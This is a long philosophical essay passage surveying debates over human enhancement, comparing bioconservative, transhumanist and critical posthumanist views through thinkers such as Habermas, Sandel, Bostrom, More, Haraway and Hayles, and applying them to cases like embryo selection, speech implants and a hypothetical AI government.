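Habermas's argument against genetic enhancement in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003) is about the relationship between parents and child, and it doesn't depend on human nature being good. Suppose a girl's parents wanted a violinist. If they only sent her to lessons, she can tell them at sixteen that they were wrong, and they will have to give reasons or back down. If they selected her genes for musical talent, she can't contest the decision in this way, because she can't undo its effect on her body. Habermas therefore doubts that she could see herself as the sole author of her life, or as her parents' equal, since she could never do to them what they did to her. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, where parents can safely assume that the child would agree.

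Opponents reply that no child picks her own genes, so a girl whose parents left them to chance didn't author them either. Bostrom also argues that health, intelligence and self-control would give a child more choice in how to live, and that descendants with better technology could undo whatever they disliked. If playing Mozart to pregnant women turned out to make their children musical, he adds, nobody would ban the music on the ground that a child might one day feel programmed.

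The short answer misses part of Habermas's concern. It can matter to someone that another person decided something for her, even if chance might have produced the same result. A student who learns that her uncle quietly arranged her university place has the same place as a student who won hers in a ballot, but her relationship with her uncle has changed.

The Mozart case is a stronger objection. Parents already make choices for children who can't object, and some of these, like a first language, are hard to undo. So Habermas has described a real kind of overreach, but parents can commit it with or without gene editing. It is worst when they aim at one career, and slight when they give a child something useful in almost any life. Habermas doubts that parents can know what will be useful, since even a good memory isn't always a blessing. That is true, but it applies equally to schooling. He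 also claims only that we "cannot rule out" the harm to the child, which is a weak basis for a ban.

### Giftedness and mastery

Arguments about a child's autonomy don't apply to adults who enhance themselves, so the American philosopher Michael Sandel wanted an objection that would cover both cases. In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel (2004) objects to the attitude behind enhancement, which he calls a "drive to mastery", a wish to remake nature, including ourselves, to suit our purposes. He argues that people with this attitude forget that their talents aren't wholly their own doing. We admire the baseball player Joe DiMaggio for his natural grace, and Sandel thinks we would be disillusioned to learn that he had taken performance-enhancing drugs.

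The attitude matters most in families. Parents can't choose what their children will be like, so they learn what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". Sandel still wants parents to have a child's illnesses treated, because healing lets her natural capacities flourish, and to help her develop her talents.

Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, argues that Sandel confuses mastery with wilfulness. A wilful person refuses any limit, whereas someone who masters a craft has to attend closely to a world that resists her and, if she aims to produce something good, submits to a standard she didn't invent. Kahane also denies that Sandel can have gifts without a giver. If God exists, nothing that happens is wholly unplanned, and a believer may have reason to accept it. If there is no God, our genes really are a matter of chance, and people who leave something to chance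 when they could make it better act as though it didn't matter. Even banning enhancement to keep some chance in our lives would be an attempt to control how much chance there is.

Kahane's argument about gifts is stronger than Sandel's, but it doesn't refute what Sandel noticed about parents. A father who could love a child only if he had chosen its traits would be a bad father whether or not God exists, and there might be more fathers like him if choosing traits became routine. Still, this is a fault in some parents, and Sandel grants that ambitious parents already push too hard. Others could select against a tendency to asthma and love the child no less.

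Later in the same essay, Sandel makes a fully secular case. He argues that if people came to see their talents as achievements for which they were responsible, their humility, sense of responsibility and solidarity would all change. Solidarity would change because successful people share with others partly because they feel lucky. But a child whose parents bought her good genes did nothing to earn them, so she has, if anything, less reason than DiMaggio to think of herself as self-made.

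### Natural and good

Kass, Fukuyama and Sandel all hold that human nature places some limits on how we may change it. Buchanan attacks that idea in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He argues that evolution is more like a tinkerer with poor materials and no interest in our welfare than the master engineer people imagine, whose finished work we would be foolish to touch. Natural selection favours traits that help organisms leave offspring. It has much less effect on how we fare after we have had children, about when our joints and arteries start to fail. Bostrom criticises nature more harshly, writing that if Mother Nature had been a real parent, "she would have been in jail for child abuse and ...". And since cruelty is as natural as kindness, anyone who wants to protect the good parts of human nature needs some other standard for picking them out.

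That is decisive against arguing straight from "natural" to "good", but a more modest conservatism survives it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that when something valuable exists, we have a reason to keep it rather than replace it with something slightly better. People feel this way about old buildings, and most feel it about their friends. The same reason would apply to humanity even if being natural had no special value, and it makes some secular sense of Leo's demand that nobody replace us. It doesn't give us a reason to keep ageing, because we can value our friends without valuing the diseases they get with age.

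### Does human uniqueness need God?

Harcourt (2026), in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, agrees with Leo that human beings are special but denies that anyone needs theology to see it. He draws on the philosopher Cora Diamond, who asked why we don't eat people. We don't see people as food at all. The wrongness of killing them for food can't be the only reason, since we wouldn't eat someone who was already dead. We also give one another names rather than numbers, and treat even a corpse with solemnity. Harcourt, following Diamond, calls these habits "modes of response". He thinks they belong to our biology, and that religions and ethical theories are rival attempts to explain what we already feel.

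Harcourt's account works better for dementia than Factor X does, because we respond to a woman with dementia as one of us, whatever she can still do. The account is weaker as a justification. If these responses are simply how our species works, a sceptic can ask why we should trust them more than disgust. Slave owners suppressed these responses for centuries, and Harcourt accepts that hostile ideologies can damage them. He could reply that a person who needs a further reason not to eat the dead has already gone wrong. That reply has some force, but it is close to what Kass said about incest.

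These responses also don't give us a reason to leave human nature alone. We would surely still name and mourn a great-grandchild whose doctors had kept her healthy to 150. Harcourt gives secular readers a reason to protect how people treat one another, which only some enhancements would threaten.

### The three cases

Leo, Fukuyama and Sandel would all welcome the speech implant for the paralysed woman, because it relieves suffering and restores something she had lost. They would be less happy about selling it to the office workers. Fukuyama would probably regulate the sale, because the workers aren't ill. Habermas's argument doesn't apply, because the buyers are adults choosing for themselves. Leo asks whether a technology helps people become "more humane and fraternal", and a firm that ranked its staff by words per minute would fail that test. But he would be objecting to the ranking, which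 the firm could do just as well with keyboards. None of these thinkers has a good argument for keeping the device from someone who simply wants to write faster.

The embryo example supports these critics better. The clinic ranks six possible children by how desirable they are, which is close to what Leo fears, and the couple have decided what they want from a child before meeting her. Catholics also object to discarding any embryos, but as Sandel observes in discussing sex selection, that objection applies whatever trait the parents select for. Habermas's argument is weaker here than it would be against gene editing, since nobody edited this child's genes. Sandel's worry about the parents' attitude still applies, and it gives the couple a reason to reconsider and the clinic a reason not to advertise scores. It doesn't justify a ban, because no law could distinguish couples who would be disappointed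 in an ordinary child from those who wouldn't.

Leo would reject the premise of the AI government, because he denies that AI systems have experiences or a conscience, or bear responsibility for what they do. Even if a machine were conscious and caring, Catholic teaching offers an argument missing from the humanist declarations, that running our own affairs is part of living well. The Commission quotes Pope Paul VI, who wrote in 1967 that people are truly human only if they are "the architects of their own progress". If life is a task as well as a gift, someone who lets a machine do the task for her misses part of life, however comfortable she is. A secular humanist can accept this argument without believing that God gave us life.

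This argument may prove less than a humanist wants. The Church accepted monarchy for centuries, and peasants whom no king consulted still had children to raise and characters to form. Citizens under the AI would have those tasks too. A humanist who rejects the AI's rule must also argue that governing a country together is one of the tasks that make a life fully human. Paul VI was writing about the development of whole peoples, which suggests that he thought so.

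## Transhumanism: the case for going beyond human limits

Transhumanists see human nature as one stage in a long process that people can now steer, while bioconservatives see it as something we have received.

Some transhumanist hopes are older than the theory of evolution. Benjamin Franklin wished to be preserved with a few friends in a cask of Madeira and woken a century later to see how America had turned out. But Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) explains that the view of present-day humanity as an early phase rather than an endpoint became plausible after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859.

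In his 1957 essay "Transhumanism", Julian Huxley compared humanity to someone who has become "managing director" of evolution without applying for the job and can't resign. He argued that people will shape the future of life on earth whether or not they act, so they should do it knowingly. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish what people should aim for, or that they should start by rebuilding themselves.

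Huxley wanted humanity to realise its possibilities as fully as it could. Most of his proposals would not alarm a bioconservative: better education, less ugly towns, and training in spiritual experience, which he thought people could learn as they learn tennis. He defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Yet he ended by hoping for an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an extinct human relative, and it isn't clear that beings so different from us would still be human.

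The philosopher Max More, who gave the word its present meaning in 1990, drops Huxley's restriction. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he reads the word in two ways. As "trans-humanism", it extends humanism and keeps its trust in reason and its preference for making a better future over praying for one. As "transhuman-ism", it goes beyond humanism in means and ends. More thinks humanists rely on education and culture alone to improve people, whereas transhumanists would also use technology on the body and brain. He denies that human nature has any "claim on our allegiance". He would count it as a success if people thoughtfully changed themselves until the word "human" no longer described them.

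Max More is unfair to humanists about the means they would use, since Condorcet hoped for better bodies as well as better schools. But humanists and transhumanists do differ about ends. A humanist can accept every tool More recommends and still ask whether the resulting beings would flourish in any way that humans have reason to care about.

He is more convincing when he says that transhumanists want continual improvement with no final state, rather than perfect people in a perfect society. He coined the word "extropia" for a goal that keeps receding. People can recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection would be, just as a patient can tell she feels better without having an idea of perfect health.

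The Transhumanist Declaration is more cautious than either man's essay. Baily and colleagues say new technologies could realistically destroy most or all of what we value, and add that "not all change is progress". Signers commit to heavy funding for work against existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term prospects. They also accept that policy should respect individual rights, show solidarity with people everywhere and take future generations into account. They don't have to enhance themselves or believe that posthuman beings would matter more than we do.

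Most secular humanists could sign nearly all of this, though some might hesitate at the commitment to the well-being of artificial minds. Religious signers needn't find that commitment strange. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's commentary, *Humanity Plus and the Transhumanist Declaration*, connects such broad concern with Joseph Smith's teaching that animals also have spirits.

### The argument from unexplored lives

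The declaration's signers believe that enhanced lives could be wonderful. Nick Bostrom argued for that belief in *Transhumanist Values* (2003), and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. The ways of living, thinking, feeling and relating to one another that are open to people now are a tiny part of those that the laws of physics allow.
2. Some of the others may be extremely valuable.
3. They may be valuable by standards we already hold, even if we can't yet appreciate them.
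4. Technology could open some of them to us at an acceptable risk.

Bostrom concludes that we have reason to explore these other ways of being, and that ideally everyone should have the opportunity.

People live only about eighty years, see a thin band of the light around them and can keep just a few things in mind at once. No law of physics fixes these limits. Bostrom adds that chimpanzees can't understand human ambitions or philosophy, and that we may be just as poorly equipped to imagine posthuman life.

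But we can infer little about the value of possible lives from their number. A huge range of lives will include many terrible ones, and saying that an untried life "may be" valuable is a weak claim because it applies to almost anything untried. The argument depends mainly on the claim that some unexplored lives would be good by our own standards. Without that claim, posthuman lives might be very good for posthuman beings but give us no particular reason to become posthuman.

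Bostrom supports this claim with the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A boy who finds string quartets dull may already have a reason to learn to listen to them. Bostrom thinks that, in the same way, some of our present ideals may lie beyond what our biology lets us reach. He therefore denies that transhumanists must favour posthuman beings over humans, since they can favour humans by helping them realise their own ideals.

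This is a good argument for small changes to the abilities people already have. A mathematician who keeps losing the thread of long proofs knows quite well what a better memory would give her. The argument weakens as the changes get larger. To be fully acquainted with a mind a thousand times more powerful than hers, she might need to have one, and by then her wants could have changed so much that her approval would be little evidence of what she values now. Prisoners given a drug that made them love their cells would approve of the drug too. So Bostrom has given people a strong reason to take steps whose value they can judge, especially steps they can reverse, but a much weaker reason to aim for the far end of the range. His word "explore" fits the case for these smaller steps better.

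### Morphological freedom and the price of a pill

Transhumanists of every political kind defend morphological freedom. More uses the phrase mainly to mean the ability of posthuman beings to take on different forms. In a 2001 essay, Anders Sandberg argued for it as a right to change one's own body and mind or to leave them as they are. He reasoned that people live and act through their bodies, so a right to live freely and pursue happiness is worth little without control over the body. A deaf woman could invoke this right to get or refuse a cochlear implant.

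Sandberg meant only that others must not interfere, and transhumanists disagree about whether they must also help. Most transhumanists leaned libertarian through the 1990s, according to More, but social democrats who call themselves "technoprogressives" have since become just as well known. In *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism* (2024), Philip treats Zoltan Istvan, who ran for US president in 2016, as representative of the libertarians. They hold that people own themselves, that free markets protect the right to enhancement, and that any attempt to limit that right violates civil liberties. The leading social democrat is the sociologist James Hughes, who wrote *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) and wants governments to embrace enhancement and make it available to everyone. Philip quotes his view that democracy itself needs "a relatively egalitarian distribution of wealth and power".

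Suppose a pill adds twenty healthy years to a life and costs as much as a house. A libertarian would let people buy it and expect the price to fall, as it did for mobile phones. Hughes would want the public to help pay, so that poor people didn't die twenty years sooner while waiting for the price to fall. Bostrom's argument supports Hughes. If longer lives are worth having because of what they contain, that is a reason for everyone to have one, and a right to buy the pill doesn't help people who can't afford it.

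The libertarians do have a serious worry about public funding. A government that pays for enhancements has to decide which ones to fund, and so which human traits it wants more of, and governments have made that decision before with terrible results.

### Transhumanists who believe in God

Most transhumanists aren't religious. More says that Christian transhumanists are very rare and Mormon ones are less rare, perhaps because Mormons believe that humans can rise to a more godlike state. The few religious transhumanists still matter to this debate because they can answer the Pope in religious terms.

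Lincoln Cannon, who co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006, argues that Christians who take theosis seriously are already transhumanists in practice. Theosis is the ancient Christian doctrine that people can and should become like God. Paul told the Romans that they could inherit God's glory with Christ, and Jesus told his disciples that they would do greater works than his. *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism* (Cannon, 2026) replies to an article in *Comment* magazine that offered Christian humanism as the corrective to transhumanism, and accuses the magazine of forgetting this doctrine.

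Two months earlier, in *Pope Leo Flatters Sister Death* (2026), Cannon had answered a speech in which Leo XIV asked whether science could defeat death and whether a deathless life would be a happy one. Cannon grants that science can't guarantee happiness. But he argues that Christians who expect the resurrection ought to work towards it, because Jesus commanded his disciples to raise the dead and the Bible teaches that faith without works is dead. He sees technology as an extension of human works that God's grace makes possible. He also prefers the Book of Mormon's description of death as an "awful monster" to Leo's description of it as a sister, which follows Saint Francis.

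Cannon has the stronger argument about prolonging life. People have used technology to do this for thousands of years, and a Church that runs hospitals can hardly object to it in itself. Theosis supports his case less. Christians who teach it, above all the Orthodox, mainly mean sharing in God's life through grace, and they think a frail old woman of ordinary intelligence can share in it deeply. An implant wouldn't bring a cruel man any closer to God. Cannon accepts that virtue is essential, so he has to show that greater power is also part of becoming like God and that it won't displace virtue.

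He tries to show this by arguing that growing power will probably destroy us unless we spread it widely and cooperate in using it, so any superhuman civilisation that lasts will probably be more compassionate than ours. But the powerful can cooperate on an enormous scale and still be indifferent to everyone else, as humans do in factory farming.

Other religious transhumanists are closer to the Pope's position. In *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a reply to Leo's encyclical, a Christian transhumanist agrees that technology must serve the least powerful and that the development of AI is becoming reckless, but suggests that Christian humanism, as a Renaissance philosophy, may lack the intellectual tools for a digital age. The reply doesn't say which tools are missing. One reader asked why Christian transhumanists talk of becoming "more than human" instead of "more fully human", as if God's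 creation of humans had not been enough. Leo also teaches that people are called to go beyond themselves, in love. The two sides agree if "more than human" means only that, but a Christian transhumanist who means new powers needs to explain why love requires them.

### Is this eugenics again?

Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Eugenicists hoped to improve humanity by influencing who had children. Under eugenic laws, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) sees transhumanism as a more extreme version of the same ambition. Torres argues that the old eugenicists wanted certain groups to dominate the rest of humanity, while transhumanists such as the technology investor Peter Thiel apparently want a new species to take over.

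One sentence in Huxley's essay does support the charge. He wrote that we must aim at "quality of people, not mere quantity", and that this called for a "concerted policy" on population growth. That is ominous from a leading eugenicist, even though the essay does not propose selective breeding and Huxley had attacked Nazi race science in the 1930s.

Huxley's link to later transhumanists is weaker than the shared name suggests. Philip reports that Huxley is regarded as the father of transhumanism, but More says that the modern movement coined the word independently and discovered Huxley's use of it years later. Even if the link were closer, Huxley's support for eugenics wouldn't refute transhumanism. Several early campaigners for birth control were also eugenicists, and few people think contraception is wrong for that reason.

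Transhumanists usually answer the charge of eugenics by appealing to individual choice. Eugenicists wanted the state to decide who should reproduce, whereas transhumanists want each person to decide about her own body. This is a complete answer to the worst of the history, because compulsory sterilisation plainly violates morphological freedom, and a movement that took that freedom seriously would have opposed it.

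But some eugenics was voluntary. In a 1962 lecture to the Eugenics Society, Huxley recommended that couples volunteer to have children with sperm from donors of outstanding quality. So leaving the choice to individuals doesn't distinguish today's transhumanists from Huxley. Anyone who finds his scheme repellent must be objecting to something other than force, most likely the belief that people with the right traits are worth more and that society should want fewer of the others.

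Transhumanists can reject that belief. A better memory can be good for the woman who has it without making her more important than her forgetful neighbour. The declaration's concern for the dignity of all people supports this view, but More's account is less clear. He reports that transhumanists typically give similar moral status to beings with similar levels of intelligence, feeling and personhood, whatever their species. This standard can include animals and machines, but it also allows beings at a higher level to claim a higher status. Allen Buchanan proposes a threshold above which extra ability adds nothing to a person's moral status. That threshold would rule out such claims, and transhumanists who want to escape the charge of eugenics should adopt it.

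Individual choice also leaves two problems unresolved. Parents who select an embryo are choosing for someone else, and a person whose colleagues have all enhanced themselves may be free to refuse in theory but not in practice.

### Do transhumanists despise humanity?

The American poet and critic Adam Kirsch makes a broader accusation in *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023). He sets transhumanists beside "Anthropocene antihumanists", who think human beings have damaged the planet so badly that our disappearance would be welcome. Kirsch thinks both groups look forward to a world without us, and warns that they could join forces against the humanists between them. Yet according to RealClearReligion's *Preserving Hope for Humanity* (2023), he ends by suggesting that even a true humanist might have to welcome such a world, though with sorrow. A writer in the Catholic magazine Commonweal draws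 a similar parallel, in which transhumanists hope for a bodiless, virtual future and antihumanists want human bodies to stop existing.

Thiel seemed to confirm these suspicions in June 2025, when Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said that the question contained many others, and answered "Yes" only when Douthat asked again more bluntly. He then said that people should be able to change their hearts, their minds and their whole bodies.

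A pause in an interview is weak evidence of what one man values, let alone what a movement values. Torres also reports that Thiel said he would rather keep his body than become a computer program, and nothing in the exchange suggests that he wants a new species to rule anybody. He was complaining, partly on Christian grounds, that transhumanists don't go far enough, because they change the body and neglect the soul. Still, the question is more awkward for a transhumanist than for most people, because someone who hopes that his descendants will be very different from us has to decide whether they would count as the human race enduring.

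In *The penalty of Adams*, the fullest reply to Kirsch, the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) argues that the supposed symmetry between transhumanists and antihumanists is false. Extinction ends all further choice, while people who transform themselves could keep human knowledge and values and add to them. New forms of life also don't have to replace old ones. Bacteria still thrive some two billion years after complex cells evolved, and birds did well while mammals spread. Ćirković says most living transhumanists neither expect nor want ordinary humans to die out.

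Ćirković is right that people who want more life and knowledge have little in common with people who want humanity to end. The parallel in Commonweal also misrepresents how many transhumanists see the body. Max More calls the human body a marvellous but flawed piece of engineering, and he and Cannon both insist that a mind must always have some physical form.

The evolutionary examples are less reassuring. Bacteria survived partly because they don't need what larger organisms need. Neanderthals, who lived much as our ancestors did, vanished within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe, though researchers still argue about why. Ćirković has shown that it is possible for ordinary humans to live alongside posthuman beings, but not that it is likely.

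He also makes a large concession when he writes that the world might still contain our values even if no beings with our bodies and minds were left. Many humanists would not find this consoling. If G. A. Cohen was right that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, a world where only other beings held our values would still have lost something. Willingness to accept that loss shows a weaker attachment to humanity than most people have, though not contempt for it, and Kirsch was right to notice this. The weaker attachment is easier to find in More than in Huxley, who at least wanted man to remain man.

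Ćirković also argues that a humanism between the two extremes is unstable, so the only real alternatives are antihumanism and transhumanism. This follows rather too easily from his definition of transhumanism as any view on which people can rationally improve the human condition, which would cover even a nurse giving vaccinations. Cannon similarly calls anyone who favours the ethical use of technology to enhance human abilities a "functional" transhumanist. Such wide definitions count many more people as transhumanists, but they leave out Kirsch's worry about whether there is a point at which improving humanity becomes replacing it.

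### The three cases

Transhumanists would approve of the speech implant for both the paralysed woman and the healthy office workers. They see no moral difference between restoring a capacity and extending one, and buyers can judge for themselves whether the device has improved their lives. Transhumanists would disagree with each other about a worker who refuses the implant. Under morphological freedom, nobody may force the surgery on him. A libertarian would probably add that an employer who prefers to hire people with implants hasn't forced anyone, while Hughes, who cares about the distribution of power, has reason to want a law protecting the worker's job. Hughes has the better position, for the same reason that a secular humanist would protect the worker.

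The declaration favours "reproductive choice technologies", so it would let the couple choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. The case for this is weaker than it looks, because morphological freedom, like the humanist ideal of self-making, covers only what people do to themselves. Bostrom's argument barely applies either, since a child who is a little cleverer than her possible siblings would still be well within the present human range. Only the ordinary liberty of parents supports the choice, and that makes it permissible but doesn't make it admirable.

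Transhumanists disagree about the AI government. Max More mentions technoprogressives who could favour a world government under a superintelligent machine, and says that even some libertarians like the idea of one as a guide or local governor. But a permanent handover would violate two of his own principles, self-direction and the decentralisation of power. Transhumanists can also argue, as people who would leave human nature alone cannot, that citizens too foolish to govern themselves well could use technology to become wiser. The Transhumanist Declaration lists this among its urgent priorities. Like the Pro-Human signatories, transhumanists might accept a trial that voters could end, but they should refuse permanent rule by the AI, because they would be giving up control over what they might become.

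## Critical posthumanism: the case against putting humans at the centre

Critical posthumanists think humanists and transhumanists are both wrong to picture a person as a self-contained mind that owns a body, reasons for itself and decides what to do with the world around it. Posthumanists call this figure the "liberal humanist subject", where "subject" means someone who thinks and acts.

Critical posthumanists argue that nobody has ever been self-sufficient. A woman writing a letter uses a language she didn't invent and a device that strangers built, and she would soon be ill without the bacteria in her gut. Posthumanists conclude that because people depend so heavily on one another, on other species and on machines, they shouldn't rank themselves above everything else and treat it as material for their own use. The premise is plainly true, but the conclusion needs more argument, because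 it's possible to depend on others and still outrank them, as a king does with his cooks.

### The cyborg

A cyborg is a mixture of organism and machine. Haraway (1991) used the figure in *A Cyborg Manifesto*, first published in 1985, to argue that three boundaries had broken down. The first separated humans from animals. She thought that neither language, tools nor social behaviour "really convincingly settles the separation". The second separated living things from machines, which had become "disturbingly lively". The third, between the physical and the non-physical, had broken down because the important part of a microchip is an invisible pattern of signals.

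Haraway cares about these boundaries for political reasons. She thinks Western writers have long sorted the world into pairs, such as mind and body, culture and nature, or male and female, and used them to justify the power of one side over the other. For instance, by describing women and colonised peoples as closer to nature, educated men could claim the right to rule them as they ruled nature. A cyborg doesn't fit on either side of these pairs, so it is a useful figure for people who want to get rid of them.

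Haraway calls cyborgs the offspring of militarism and capitalism, and points out that poorly paid women in Asia make the chips. She thinks a cyborg world could impose a final "grid of control on the planet", or could be one where people are unafraid of their kinship with animals and machines. She wants readers to keep both possibilities in mind.

Haraway is right that the case for human privilege is weak when it rests on a unique ability, and it has become weaker now that machines can hold a conversation. But a blurred boundary can still separate very different things, as dusk separates day from night. If a chatbot feels nothing, a dog's moral claims are much closer to ours than to the chatbot's. Haraway gives good reasons to distrust the old rankings, but little help in deciding which differences should matter instead.

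### Can a mind leave its body?

In *How We Became Posthuman*, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles (1999) began with a passage by the roboticist Hans Moravec that horrified her. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that strips away a patient's brain layer by layer and copies the information in each layer into a computer. The patient wakes up inside the machine with his consciousness unchanged. Hayles asked how an intelligent man could believe this.

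Her answer goes back to the 1940s, when engineers and mathematicians such as Claude Shannon defined information without reference to whatever carries it. This definition was useful because the same message can travel by wire or by radio. But Hayles thinks people then came to believe that information exists apart from any physical thing, and that a mind is simply information, so it could move between bodies without loss. She objects that a human mind belongs to a body with a long evolutionary history, which no computer shares and which affects how we think and act at every level.

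The argument is weaker against uploading than she suggests. Information always needs a carrier, but so does a song, and people can copy a song from vinyl to a computer. Transhumanists such as Max More already accept that a mind must have some physical form. How much a person would change without hunger, tiredness or a pulse is still an open question, and Moravec had no good reason to assume that they wouldn't change at all.

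Hayles points out that in Moravec's story about uploading, "you" choose to leave your body, as if you were its owner and not the body itself. She concludes that he keeps the humanist picture of the self and adds immortality to its privileges. She fears a culture of people who treat their bodies as "fashion accessories", and hopes for one that uses information technology while accepting that human life is finite and depends on a material world. But a transhumanist could accept that dependence and still want another hundred years in a healthy body.

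Hayles has since gone further. Gardels (2026), in *We Are Already Post-Human*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, reports her view that humans were never separate from their surroundings and are now in a "deeply symbiotic relationship" with computers. If all the computers failed, rich societies couldn't transport food or fly aircraft. She says that thinking and deciding now take place in "cognitive assemblages", networks of people and machines. In *The End of Being Human*, Hayles defines cognition as sensing information, interpreting it and acting on it in a context that gives it meaning. This definition doesn't require consciousness, so a spam filter can take part in a person's thinking without having any moral claim on them.

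Gardels sees this as partway to the Singularity, meaning the full fusion of humans and intelligent machines, and he thinks it blurs who is in control. Hayles rejects the hope of uploading minds. Herbrechter, too, counts talk of humans becoming machines as transhumanism. If Hayles is right that people have always lived in such networks, our description of humans has changed most.

Depending on a machine is also different from fusing with it or obeying it. A patient on a ventilator can't live without it, but doctors still choose the settings. Our dependence on computers makes it more important to know who controls them.

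### "Man" as the measure of all things

Critical posthumanists draw on two earlier philosophers. In his *Letter on Humanism* (1947), Martin Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, objected that humanists define man as a rational animal and then treat the definition as settled. He thought humans were distinctive because they can wonder that anything exists at all, and that they should be guardians of the world, not its masters. Michel Foucault argued in *The Order of Things* (1966) that "man", as an object of special sciences, was an invention of the previous two centuries. If our ways of organising knowledge changed again, he wrote, this idea of man might vanish "like a face drawn in the sand".

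In *The Posthuman*, Rosi Braidotti (2013) takes Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of a perfectly proportioned man in a circle and square as the emblem of humanism. She argues that once people treat this white, able-bodied European as the standard for everyone, being different from him comes to mean being worth less, which leaves some people "more mortal than others."

Braidotti does not want her criticism of an ideal to be confused with contempt for human beings, so she discusses a Finnish teenager who murdered eight people at his school in 2007. Before the killings, he had posted a video of himself in a T-shirt with the words "Humanity is overrated".

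Braidotti's criticism of the humanist ideal is largely right, but neither it nor Sylvia Wynter's similar history requires moving humans from the centre. To show that we should stop caring more about people than about horses, Braidotti needs a separate argument about animals.

### A letter to the Pope

Francesca Ferrando has done more than most to distinguish critical posthumanism from transhumanism. According to a passage quoted in *On Progress and Reason*, an article in a sociology journal, both groups think that what counts as human can change. Transhumanists conclude that people may be improved, while posthumanists doubt that there was ever one proper way to be human. Ferrando also favours precaution with new technology and fears that transhumanists' confidence in human mastery could justify new inequalities.

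In paragraph 172 of his encyclical, Pope Leo XIV wrote that some "post-humanist currents" imagine "second-class" human beings who serve elites. The Global Posthuman Network, an international community of scholars and others, replied with an *Open Request for Dialogue with Pope Leo XIV on Posthumanism* (2026). Its signatories, some of them Catholics, say that Leo has confused them with transhumanists. They have argued for decades that no human being is more human than another, and that nobody's dignity depends on ability, wealth or enhancement. They asked to meet him and pointed out that their supporters include scholars cited in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, the Vatican document that the encyclical draws on.

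They are right about their own tradition. Leo's description fits Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska much better. Their book *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014) proposes replacing the basic rights of unenhanced people, "Humanity 1.0", with duties towards an enhanced "Humanity 2.0", as *On Progress and Reason* recounts. But Fuller and Lipinska are unusual even among transhumanists, whose declaration defends individual rights, so it would also have been unfair for Leo to write "transhumanist" instead.

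The signatories also claim too much. They write that there are "no beings of greater or lesser worth", since everything that exists shares the same dignity. But I doubt that any signatory would object to a doctor killing malaria parasites to save a child, which treats the child as worth more than the parasites.

### Removing humans from the centre for profit

Posthumanists also disagree with transhumanists about who will own the technology. Braidotti argues that companies have already stopped putting humans at the centre, because they will trade in any living thing that makes money. She calls the result a "perverse form of the posthuman". For example, farmers in Europe fed cattle on the remains of other animals, which gave them mad cow disease. In the early 2000s, the Japanese government subsidised each cow by $2,555 a year, when the average income in Ethiopia was $120.

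A sympathetic critic applies this to enhancement in *On Progress and Reason*. Fuller and Lipinska would encourage people to treat their genes as inherited capital and to take risks with their own bodies. In an unequal society, the poor would have the most reason to accept those risks, and the rich could buy whatever worked. The critic adds that technology companies already extract data from people's lives to predict and steer their behaviour, so critical posthumanists who call for moving humans from the centre need to specify which kind of centrality they oppose.

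This is a strong case against leaving enhancement to the market, but it has little force against transhumanists like James Hughes, who want governments to make enhancement available to everyone. It also relies on ranking humans above other animals, which posthumanists reject. The figures about Japanese cows are shocking mainly because most of us think an Ethiopian child matters more than a cow.

### Where to put a data centre

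Critical posthumanists propose that technology should serve a web of beings who depend on one another. A writer in the art magazine springerin (2016) describes the hoped-for relationship between species as "non-hierarchical and more egalitarian".

Suppose a company is choosing between two sites for a data centre, a building full of computers that need constant cooling. At the cheaper site, it would cool them by evaporating water from a stream, leaving too little each summer for the fish to survive. Nobody drinks from the stream or fishes in it. At the other site, it would use air cooling, which needs almost no water but more electricity.

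Planners who count only human interests would choose the stream. Posthumanists would count the fish and the plants on the bank for their own sake. They would also trace the effects further than a planning inquiry usually does, to the miners who dig up the metals and the families living beside the power station. They might also want someone to speak for the stream at the hearing. New Zealand's parliament did something similar in 2017, when it made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians, though it took the idea from the Māori who live along the river, not from university theorists.

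These changes are real improvements. But secular humanists who accept a duty of care to all sentient beings would count the fish too, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about the plants and the stream. And posthumanists can't easily say what to do when members of the web have conflicting needs. The extra electricity used at the second site could harm animals elsewhere, or the cheaper site might let a hospital afford better scans. To choose, the planners have to decide which harms are worse, and they can't work that out from an ideal of equality between species.

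### Who is responsible?

Rehmann (2026) makes the most serious objection in *Like a Face Drawn in the Sand*. He argues that theorists who erase what is specific to humans excuse humans from responsibility for what they do to nature, just when climate change makes that responsibility urgent. Nolen Gertz makes a similar charge in "Posthumanism's Revolt Against Responsibility" (Commonweal, 2023).

Hayles is the most exposed to it, because she writes that conscious agency "has never been 'in control'". The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that people must not hand over judgement to computers, and she detects "panic" in his insistence. Her own model is the navigation of a large ship. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins found that no single sailor works out the ship's position, which takes the crew, charts and instruments together.

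The ship is a good example, but it also supports Weizenbaum. When a ship runs aground, investigators ask what the captain knew and whether the owners had repaired the radar. A captain can be responsible without complete command of herself or her surroundings, but she must be able to understand reasons, foresee some of the consequences of her actions and change what she is doing. Hayles hasn't shown that people lack these abilities.

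Other posthumanists reply that they want more responsibility. Haraway writes that "we can be responsible for machines". Braidotti says that the point of taking "Man" off his pedestal is to hold actual people accountable for what they do. Her example is the death of the Libyan ruler Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Reporters focused on the rebels who killed him and paid less attention to the American drone, controlled from a base near Las Vegas, that had attacked his convoy. Tracing the whole network of people and machines involved identifies more people who may be accountable.

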